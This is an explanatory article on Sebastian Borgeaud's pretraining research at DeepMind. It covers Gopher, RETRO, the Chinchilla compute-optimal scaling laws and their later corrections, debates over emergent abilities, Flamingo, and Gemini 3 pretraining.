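# Sebastian Borgeaud on compute-optimal scaling and pretraining at DeepMind

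## His first language models at DeepMind, Gopher and RETRO (2021)

Sebastian Borgeaud is a researcher at Google DeepMind. He works on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model, and has co-authored several papers on how large these models should be and what they should learn from. In 2025 he co-led pretraining for Gemini 3, Google's main model of that year. In his first podcast interview, The MAD Podcast's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), he traced his path from Europe to Cambridge to DeepMind. He also explained why he moved from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, often in a game or simulation, to work with real-world data. By the end of 2021 he was listed near the top of the author lists on two DeepMind papers about language models. One described Gopher, a very large model, and the other described RETRO, a much smaller model that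 could look things up.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model is a huge formula whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the probability it gives each possible next token. In pretraining, computers run the formula over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

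A language model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If the next token after "Beavers build their homes in" is "ponds", and the model gave "ponds" a probability of 1/4, its loss on that token is about 1.39. If more training raises the probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69. Prediction quality is usually measured by the average loss over many tokens, and a lower average means better predictions.

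Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP. For a standard language model with N parameters and D training tokens, C ≈ 6 × N × D. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and doubling either number doubles the compute.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that predicts the loss of other runs from model size, data and compute. For example, if models with 100, 200 and 400 million parameters reached losses of 4.00, 3.80 and 3.61, each doubling would cut the loss by 5%, so a model with 800 million should reach about 3.43. A laboratory can make this prediction before paying for the run. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. OpenAI then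 trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and found that the gains continued at a scale nobody had tried before.

### Gopher

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six transformers with 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, the largest of which is called Gopher. Borgeaud is second of 80 authors. The paper's statement of contributions credits him, each time jointly with others, with work on the model's design, the software that spread it over many chips, and the dataset. Gopher had to be spread over many chips because its parameters and the optimiser's state took up 2.5 tebibytes of memory, and each chip core had 16 gibibytes.

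All six models trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection, MassiveText, which held 2.35 billion English-language documents. Web pages made up 58% of the training text and books 27%, with news, code and Wikipedia supplying the rest. The team filtered out poor and repetitive text, near-duplicates, and documents that overlapped heavily with the tests, and found that successive stages of this filtering improved the models. Because the text was the same throughout, differences between the models come down to size and the compute that goes with it. By the rule above, the 7.1-billion model took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to train and Gopher about 5 × 10²³, or about 40 times as much. The success of Chinchilla, a smaller DeepMind model that beat Gopher in 2022, called into question the choice to train every model on the same amount of text.

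The team tested the models on 152 tasks. Earlier language models had published scores on 124 of them, and Gopher beat the best of those scores on 100. Reading comprehension shows the effect of size most clearly. On a multiple-choice exam for high-school pupils, where guessing earns 25%, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 30.6% and Gopher 71.6%. The previous best language model, with 530 billion parameters, had scored 47.9%. Crowd workers scored 69.4% on the same exam, and the ceiling for careful human readers was about 94%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. A panel of forecasters had expected models to reach Gopher's score between June 2022 and June 2023. Later models have scored far higher on all these tests.

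Larger models were also better at fact-checking. Rae and colleagues had models label claims as supported, refuted, or impossible to settle on the evidence. When the models were given only the claim, the larger ones did better mostly because they were better at distinguishing supported claims from refuted ones, but they were no better at distinguishing refuted claims from those that could not be settled. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models had more factual knowledge but no deeper understanding of misinformation.

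Mathematics and logic improved least with scale. Compared with the best of the smaller models in its family, Gopher improved by more than 25% on 79 of the 152 tasks and by less on 57. It showed no improvement on the remaining 16, and did worse on a few of them, including high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. Borgeaud and his co-authors thought it unlikely that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. They suggested that predicting text rewards a model for picking up many loosely connected facts, while mathematics is hard to compress, but they acknowledged that new reasoning abilities might appear in still larger models.

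Two features of the setup limit what these results show. Apart from plain text prediction, the tasks were multiple-choice, and the team counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer. The model couldn't work through a calculation first, so the test format partly explains its poor results in mathematics. The family also has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so where Gopher did well and the smaller models were close to guessing, the data don't show whether performance improved steadily or suddenly with size.

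The paper also discussed harms at length. It defined toxic language as "a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. To measure toxicity, the researchers took prompts from a large public set, had the models continue each one 25 times, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. Larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text than smaller ones did, though this effect levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low at every model size and slightly below that of the training text. Larger models were therefore better at matching their prompts, as one would expect from better prediction.

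Larger models were also better at detecting toxic comments. Rae and colleagues gave the models a few labelled comments and asked them to classify new ones, scoring the answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The small models did no better than chance, while Gopher reached about 0.76 with 20 examples. That was still well short of purpose-built classifiers, and Gopher's judgements were biased against some social groups. Because a model trained without toxic text may be poor at recognising it, the researchers preferred to address many harms after pretraining, for each application, rather than remove all toxic text from the training data. They added that this was an empirical bet, and that if later fixes failed, the mistakes would remain until the next expensive training run.

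When the team put a description of a polite, respectful assistant in front of the conversation, toxicity stopped rising with model size and tended to fall a little. This simple fix was not robust, however. In parallel work, DeepMind researchers used Gopher itself to generate hostile questions that got the polite version to insult the user and recite discriminatory jokes.

Making the models larger did not eliminate bias. The link between occupations and gendered words did not consistently weaken or strengthen as models grew, and the measurement was sensitive to wording. Changing "was" to "is" in the test sentence shifted the result. A test on dialect is easier to interpret. All the models predicted tweets in African American-aligned English less well than tweets in White-aligned English. Larger models predicted both better, but the improvement was about the same for each, so the gap remained.

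In one of the paper's sample conversations, a user asked who won the women's US Open in 2021. Gopher's reply was Naomi Osaka, and when the user asked whether it had any uncertainty about its answers, the reply was no. The winner was Emma Raducanu. MassiveText, the training data, dated from November 2020, ten months before the match, so a larger model trained on the same text could not have learned the result.

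### RETRO

The second paper, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, also came out in December 2021. Adding parameters to a language model makes it do more calculation for each token and memorise more of its training text. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two effects by leaving much of the memorising to an external database. They called the result RETRO, for Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer. Borgeaud is the first of 28 authors, but the slides for their conference talk, *RETRO*, list him, Arthur Mensch, Jordan Hoffmann and Laurent Sifre as equal contributors.

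The team first built a database by cutting a multilingual version of MassiveText into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, they stored the text, the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the chunk's content. BERT, an older Google language model, computed the embeddings, which were similar for passages with similar content. The team didn't update BERT while training RETRO, since they would then have had to recompute the embeddings for the entire database repeatedly. RETRO drew on 600 billion tokens of stored text during training and 1.75 trillion in the tests, which the abstract rounds up to 2 trillion.

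RETRO could use a database of this size because it indexed text by chunk rather than by token. An earlier method, kNN-LM, stored an index entry for every token and needed 15 terabytes for the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. At that rate, RETRO's full database would have needed about 6,500 terabytes, whereas its index took 93.

One of the paper's samples shows the rest of the method. RETRO's prompt was "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build", which served as the first chunk.

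1. BERT turned the chunk into an embedding, and a search program looked for the stored chunks at the smallest distance from it, ‖BERT(chunk) − BERT(stored chunk)‖². The search is approximate, and its time grows only with the logarithm of the database's size, so it takes about 10 milliseconds over 2 trillion tokens. One passage that came back was about beaver lodges in wooded ponds. Another had almost the same first words as the prompt, and went on to describe how beavers block streams, gnaw down trees and steer with their broad tails.

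2. A small second network, the encoder, processed each passage together with the main network's internal state for the beaver chunk. What it extracted from a passage therefore depended on what the search had been for.

3. The main network then predicted the next 64 tokens. At every third layer or so, an operation named chunked cross-attention compared each token position with every position in the retrieved passages, turned the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and mixed the passages into the prediction in those proportions.

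4. When those 64 tokens were complete, they became the new query and the search ran again.

The one-chunk delay is important because the model cannot look up neighbours for a chunk it is still predicting. Each token therefore draws directly on passages found for the previous chunk. The probability of a token in chunk u depends on all earlier tokens and on Ret(C₁), …, Ret(Cᵤ₋₁), where Ret(C) is what the search returned for chunk C. The first chunk has no retrieved passages to draw on. In training, the team also excluded any neighbour from the same document as the query, since its continuation could have contained the words the model was supposed to predict.

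With retrieval on, the model's sample stayed on beavers, their strong teeth and their flat tails, but with retrieval off it drifted to frogs, golden retrievers, kangaroos and meerkats. The sample with retrieval still had errors, describing beavers gnawing at rocks and confusing their dams with their houses. It is also a single sample from a hand-picked prompt, so the argument has to rest on the measurements.

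RETRO's best-known result, stated in the abstract, is that it performed comparably to GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 with 25 times fewer parameters. The models were scored on how well they predicted text from the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text. In the detailed comparison, RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, beat both Jurassic-1, with 178 billion (24 times larger), and Gopher, with 280 billion (37 times larger), on most parts of the Pile. Borgeaud and colleagues left GPT-3 out of that comparison because the other two already beat it on nearly every part. RETRO also took much less compute to train. It trained on about 419 billion tokens, which by the 6 × N × D rule is around a seventeenth of GPT-3's compute, not counting the work of embedding the database.

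These results all concern text prediction. Borgeaud and his colleagues trained plain transformers of four sizes, up to 7 billion parameters, as a baseline. Retrieval helped at each size about as much as a tenfold increase in parameters would have, but it did not help on every kind of text. On mathematics problems and chat logs from a software forum, RETRO was no better than the plain model of the same size, probably because the passages it found were of no use (a worked sum is little help with a sum on different numbers).

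Question answering was a harder test. After extra training on a standard set of questions, with passages from a specialised retriever instead of the BERT search, RETRO gave exactly the right answer 45.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the plain model without passages. The best existing systems, which were built for the task, scored above 50%. Borgeaud and his colleagues suspected that RETRO made too little use of the retrieved passages.

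They also found that they could add retrieval to a transformer that had already been trained. They froze its existing weights and trained only the new retrieval parts, which made up less than 10% of the weights in the largest model. After training on 3% as many sequences as the original pretraining used, the converted model performed nearly as well as one trained with retrieval from the beginning.

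A model that retrieves from a database of web text may find the test answers there, and this was clearly a problem on one benchmark made of Wikipedia articles. The benchmark measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. The baseline had a perplexity of 22.96. Retrieval from Wikipedia reduced it to 18.97, and retrieval from all of MassiveText reduced it to 3.92, a figure so low that Borgeaud and his coauthors attributed it partly to overlap their cleaning had missed.

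Borgeaud and colleagues tested how much of RETRO's advantage came from leakage, meaning test text that also appeared in the training data. For each chunk of test text, they found the ten nearest chunks in the training data and measured the longest run of tokens it shared with any of them. They divided that length by the chunk's length to get r, which ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the whole chunk is there). They then rescored RETRO and a plain transformer on only the chunks with r below a limit, and lowered the limit step by step. RETRO's advantage shrank as the limit fell, which indicates that it had benefited more from the overlap than the transformer had. But at the strictest limit, 12.5%, where the remaining chunks shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their nearest matches, RETRO still predicted the text better. They concluded that leakage explained only a modest part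 of the gains.

That is good evidence that word-for-word copying doesn't explain all of the gains. It is weaker evidence against looser kinds of overlap, because the test counts identical runs of tokens and would miss a paraphrase. Other researchers rebuilt the model in 2023 to investigate further. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* examines where the gains come from, and *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* compares RETRO with GPT models pretrained on the same schedule.

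The team also tested RETRO on 23 Wikipedia articles, including Emma Raducanu's, that editors had created or heavily rewritten in September 2021, after the team had collected its data. RETRO predicted these articles better than the plain transformer at every size, which is hard to explain by copying. But the database was also older than the articles, so the improvement came from related earlier text, which did not include Raducanu's US Open win that month. The team argued that adding new documents to the database might be enough to keep such a model up to date, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed for retraining, but this experiment did not test that.

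## Chinchilla and the split between model size and data (2022 onward)

DeepMind trained Gopher and the smaller models in its family on the same amount of text, so comparing them could not show whether Gopher's extra compute would have been better used on more text. Under the 6 × N × D rule, doubling a model's parameters on a fixed compute budget requires halving its training tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget.

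In 2021 the standard guide to that split was *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. They trained Gopher, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on about 300 billion tokens each, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion.

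In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that all these models were too large for their compute budgets. Borgeaud is the second of the paper's 22 authors, and the paper lists the same four equal contributors as the RETRO paper.

### Three estimates of the best split

The team trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used these runs to estimate the best split between model size and data in three ways.

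For the first estimate, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. They then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. For the second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, giving larger models fewer tokens so that the total compute stayed the same. At each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the smallest models were too small and the largest had too little text. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss. For the third, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

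The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the third. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, so four times the compute should go to a model about twice as large, trained on about twice as much text. The second method gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on code.

The three methods gave an optimal model size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget. But that budget was about 190 times the largest one used in the second method, so this was a long extrapolation.

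### The formula and its optimum

The formula in the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word comes next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, E, α and β come from fitting the formula to the runs.

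To find the best split for a budget C, replace D with C/(6N), which leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

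If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, which is the equal-growth rule. The two loss terms are then also equal at the optimum, so comparing them for a given model shows whether it is short of parameters or text.

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These came from a faulty fit, which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected to E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The corrected values give the following predictions:

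| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| About 100 times the compute, equal growth from Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| About 100 times the compute, Kaplan's growth from Gopher | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 0.016 | 0.084 | 1.917 |

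Gopher's shortage of text hurts its performance more than twice as much as its limited size does. Chinchilla, the model the team built to test the prediction, is close to balanced. For its budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula's optimum is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

The third row multiplies both of Chinchilla's numbers by ten. This is consistent with the projections of Hoffmann and colleagues, who estimated that a 520-billion-parameter model would be optimal at about 60 times Gopher's compute and a 1-trillion-parameter model at 221 times. A model of Gopher's size would be optimal only with about 17 times Gopher's compute. It would also need roughly 6 to 7 trillion tokens, and that much good text may not exist.

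### Chinchilla against Gopher

Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios). On the high-school reading exam it scored 82.3% to Gopher's 71.6%. Its average on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests, was 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text from every part of the Pile better, though Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because the extra training text raised the risk that some of the test text was in the training data.

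Some of Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from differences other than the split between model size and data. By the 6 × N × D rule, Chinchilla used about 17% more compute, although Hoffmann and colleagues treated the budgets as equal. The loss formula suggests that this extra compute accounts for less than a third of the predicted difference in loss. The team had also switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these changes alone lowered the loss.

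Chinchilla and Gopher were also the only two comparable runs at that scale. A smaller test with fewer complications supports the same conclusion. The team trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one at the size Kaplan's law recommended (about 4.7 billion parameters) and one at the size their own law recommended (about 2.8 billion). The smaller model reached a lower loss.

### Corrections and later checks

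The third method was the weakest. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts. The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the other two methods implied about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had also given far too narrow a range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

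Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused part of the poor fit, because it inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Borgeaud explained on Twitter in 2024 that the rest came from the team averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. A fitting program stops when its improvements become small enough, and averaging over 400 runs made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before reaching the best constants. It also stopped early in the uncertainty estimates, which is why the range was so narrow.

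With the fit corrected, the third method also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which supports the paper's main advice. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, however, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data.

A second puzzle was why Kaplan's team had reached such a different answer. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. Two papers from June 2024 tested and rejected this explanation.

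Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the conflict to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but it is roughly half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, and many of Kaplan's models were that small or smaller. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, removed the table from the count, and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used. The simulation gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left the table out.

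Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked from the other direction. They copied Kaplan's set-up, got an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, and then fixed one thing at a time:

- Counting the compute in the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had ignored, brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- Shortening the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from zero, brought it to 0.60. Kaplan's warm-up was so long that small models were still in it when they should have finished training.
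- Matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, brought it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the optimiser separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with a learning rate that never fell after the warm-up.

The two papers differ on how much the counting matters. Porian and colleagues attribute about two-fifths of the gap to it, while Pearce and Song found that changes to the training schedule made little difference. But both got close to Chinchilla's exponent, so Borgeaud and his co-authors' conclusion was sounder than their explanation of why Kaplan's differed.

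Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another discrepancy. They recalculated the parameter counts of 50 Chinchilla models from their published designs. With the standard formula, none of the counts matched the paper, and the largest difference was 15.2%. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it steady as compute grew. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model made the ratio drift with compute, because that number is a much larger share of a small model's size. Pearce and Song had found the same kind of error in Kaplan's work.

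Work from 2026 has criticized the formula more than the advice. The second method also has a weakness, because it fits a symmetrical parabola to a valley in the loss that is lopsided whenever α and β differ. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in these fits. The choice of runs also matters. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), researchers fitted formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then predicted runs with other ratios. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, Chinchilla's formula averaged 0.78 and Kaplan's 0.50. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a hybrid that keeps Chinchilla's exponents but lets model size and the amount of text interact, as in Kaplan's formula. On one large set of runs, its error was about a third of Chinchilla's when predicting larger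 models and less than half when predicting longer training. For the most distant predictions, the hybrid was barely better.

### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla's law minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but leaves out the compute needed to use the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to read or produce a token, so a model with half the parameters needs about half the compute each time it is used.

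Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with a model of 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's 70 billion. By the corrected formula, the smaller model would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or just over 100 per parameter, and about 30% more training compute. Once in use, it would need 70 billion fewer operations than Chinchilla for each token it processed. After about 2.5 trillion such tokens, the savings would equal the extra training compute, and a popular service can process that many quickly.

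Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, built this cost into the scaling law. They concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla's law recommends. They tested the idea by training 47 models and found that quality kept improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But laws fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra tokens at these extremes, so the 35-billion-parameter model might need somewhat more text than the formula suggests.

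Borgeaud connected Chinchilla with serving cost in his December 2025 interview on The MAD Podcast. The original paper also noted that Chinchilla was cheaper to run than Gopher as well as better. The same concern now leads developers to train models on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio would give. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and previously worked on Google's AI chips, estimated that current models may train on about 100 times as much. According to Podcast Digest's *How GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini are actually trained and served*, he assumed that a developer spends about equally on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving. For a model that uses about 100 billion parameters per token, he arrived at 150 to 200 trillion training tokens, compared with 2 trillion under Chinchilla's ratio. This is a rough estimate based on assumed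 spending and traffic, and the true figure for any particular model could be very different.

### Loss and particular abilities

Chinchilla's law predicts average loss over a large body of text. Developers usually want to know something more specific, such as whether the next model will be able to do multi-digit arithmetic, which is hard to infer from a small fall in average loss.

Borgeaud also co-authored *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On tasks that test such an ability, models score near chance over a wide range of sizes, then do much better above a certain size. Extrapolating from the small models would therefore give the wrong forecast for larger ones.

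In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who later worked together on the 2025 check of Chinchilla, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises their argument that a steady improvement can look sudden if the score is a steep function of it. For example, if a sum's answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently of the others, answers about 0.1% of such sums correctly. At 80% per token it answers 11% correctly, and at 95% it answers 60%. A researcher who tested only a few model sizes would see no improvement and then a jump, even though the accuracy per token had risen steadily.

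*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes this. One of its objections is that smooth scores can improve without any gain in ability. The Brier score, for example, measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, and lower is better. On four-option questions whose right answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores much better, at 0.75, even though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

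The same researchers compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved, even when they measured it with smooth scores. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

The scoring argument is convincing for long answers marked all-or-nothing, but it does not explain these results. If the thresholds are real, a developer can use Chinchilla's law to estimate when a planned model will reach a given loss, but not which abilities will appear at that loss, unless someone has already trained a model past that point.

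## Leading Gemini pretraining and the case that scaling continues (2022–2026)

A month after the Chinchilla paper, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Flamingo*, joined Chinchilla to a network for images and trained the combination to describe photographs and short videos and answer questions about them. Borgeaud is one of *Flamingo*'s 27 authors but not a lead contributor. He went on to help lead pretraining for Gemini, Google's current family of models, which handles images differently. In December 2025, a month after Gemini 3 came out, he argued publicly that pretraining still had plenty of room to improve.

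### Flamingo

Flamingo's vision encoder, which the team had already trained to match pictures with captions, turns each image into a grid of numbers. A small network called a resampler condenses the grid into 64 visual tokens, regardless of the image's size or the video's length. Chinchilla handles the text. The team kept the encoder and Chinchilla fixed and trained only the resampler and some new layers inserted between Chinchilla's own.

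The new layers use cross-attention, the same operation that mixes retrieved passages into RETRO's predictions. Each layer compares the text with the visual tokens, multiplies the result by a gate, tanh(α), and adds it to the numbers passing through Chinchilla. Because α starts at zero and tanh(0) is zero, the new layers add nothing at first, and the combined model predicts text exactly as Chinchilla would. As training moves α away from zero, the images gradually begin to affect its predictions. In a test on a version with about 3 billion parameters, removing the gate made training unstable and lowered the average score on five tasks from 70.7% to 66.5% of the best published results.

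All the training data came from the web, including 43 million webpages with the pictures in their original places, about 2.1 billion captioned images and 27 million captioned videos. The webpages mattered most, and without them the small version's average score fell to 53.4. They alternate pictures and text, like the prompts Flamingo later had to handle.

In those prompts, the user shows the model a few worked examples of a task and then a new case, and the model's parameters don't change. With 32 examples per task, the full 80-billion-parameter model beat all earlier systems that used few or no examples. On six of the 16 tasks, it also beat the best systems trained specially for the task, on 6,000 to 46,000 examples. The team had not used four of those six tests when designing the model, so tuning to the test is an unlikely explanation. On the other tasks, specialised systems still did better.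 For example, Flamingo scored 67.6% on a large set of questions about photographs, compared with 80.2% for a system trained on 444,000 examples.

Freezing Chinchilla was important. When the team let training update the language model in the small version of Flamingo, the average score fell from 70.7 to 62.7, which Alayrac and colleagues attributed to the model forgetting what it had learned from text. Freezing also meant that Flamingo inherited Chinchilla's weaknesses, including its tendency to make things up.

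Google trains Gemini as a single network on text, images, audio and video from the beginning, so there is no finished language model to protect. On The MAD Podcast, Borgeaud said this approach has two drawbacks, though he thought the benefits outweighed them. The different kinds of data interact, so researchers have more to consider with each change. Images also tend to take up more input than text, so they need more compute to process. This had also been a problem for Flamingo, which, to save compute, used only the first five images in any stretch of a webpage.

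Including more of one type of data in the training mixture also leaves less room for others. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, compared pretraining to a zero-sum game between types of data, according to notes that gdymind took at a question session at NeurIPS 2025.

### Pretraining Gemini 3

By 2025 Borgeaud was working with a much larger team than Flamingo's. In remarks quoted in TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, he estimated that 150 to 200 people worked day to day on Gemini pretraining, across data, the model, infrastructure and evaluations. Coordinating them was a large part of the job. He thought getting progress out of everyone mattered more than letting a few people move ahead quickly.

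The group relied on many small gains. Suppose a team finds twenty changes that each let a model reach a given loss with 3% less compute. If the changes don't interfere with each other, the team needs about 54% of the original compute, although outsiders wouldn't have noticed any single change.

The condition about interference explains why Borgeaud described good research taste as being "allergic to complexity". A complicated change can make everyone else's next experiment harder. He spoke of a limited budget for complexity and research risk, and said that the team would often give up some performance for a simpler version of an idea. The simpler version can lead to a better model in the long run, because a complicated method that improves the current model by 2% might prevent two later improvements of the same size.

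An improvement also had to hold up at larger scale and after post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Scale matters because the team tries most ideas on models much smaller than the one it will release, and results from small models can be misleading, as they were for Kaplan's team. Post-training matters because a change that lowers the pretraining loss is of little use if it doesn't improve the finished assistant.

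Both tests depend on evaluations that a team can run early and with little compute, yet still predict how well the finished model will perform. Borgeaud considered evaluation one of the hardest and most underrated problems in the field, partly because test questions leak into training data.

### Whether pretraining had hit a wall

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computers keep getting better but the supply of text does not grow with them, because "we have but one internet". In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform what models could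 do.

Borgeaud's interview came out a month later. His first argument was that his team still found improvements almost every day. He is in a good position to know, but he was describing unpublished work at his own company, and he didn't say how large the improvements were. If each were half the size of last year's, progress would slow down even if the team found just as many.

He also argued that progress from one generation of models to the next had not slowed. As evidence, he said that his colleagues at Google were spending more and more time using the models for their own work, and that each new generation could help with things the last one couldn't. Such use is harder to fake than a benchmark score, but it has since become weaker evidence of how good the models are. By April 2026, every Gemini engineer had to use internal AI agents for complex tasks, and Google ranked teams by how much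 they used its coding tool, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which cites The Information.

Borgeaud thought that scale still mattered and still improved models predictably. But by the corrected Chinchilla formula, the first tenfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by about 0.053, and the next by about 0.035. A laboratory that relied on scale alone would therefore get a smaller improvement from each tenfold increase in compute.

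Perhaps for this reason, he thought that people overrated scale, and that better architecture and data now did more for pretraining. Gemini 3, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore have more parameters without a proportional increase in compute per token.

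Borgeaud and Sutskever both thought that more compute alone would not be enough and that research ideas had become more important. But Borgeaud expected a steady supply of improvements to pretraining, with no slowdown for at least a year, while Sutskever expected the field to need a new way of training. Dean also doubted that pretraining was reaching a limit. According to gdymind's notes, he answered that Gemini had trained on only a portion of the available video. That is a reason to doubt that data in general is running out, but it does not show how much additional video would help with reasoning or code.

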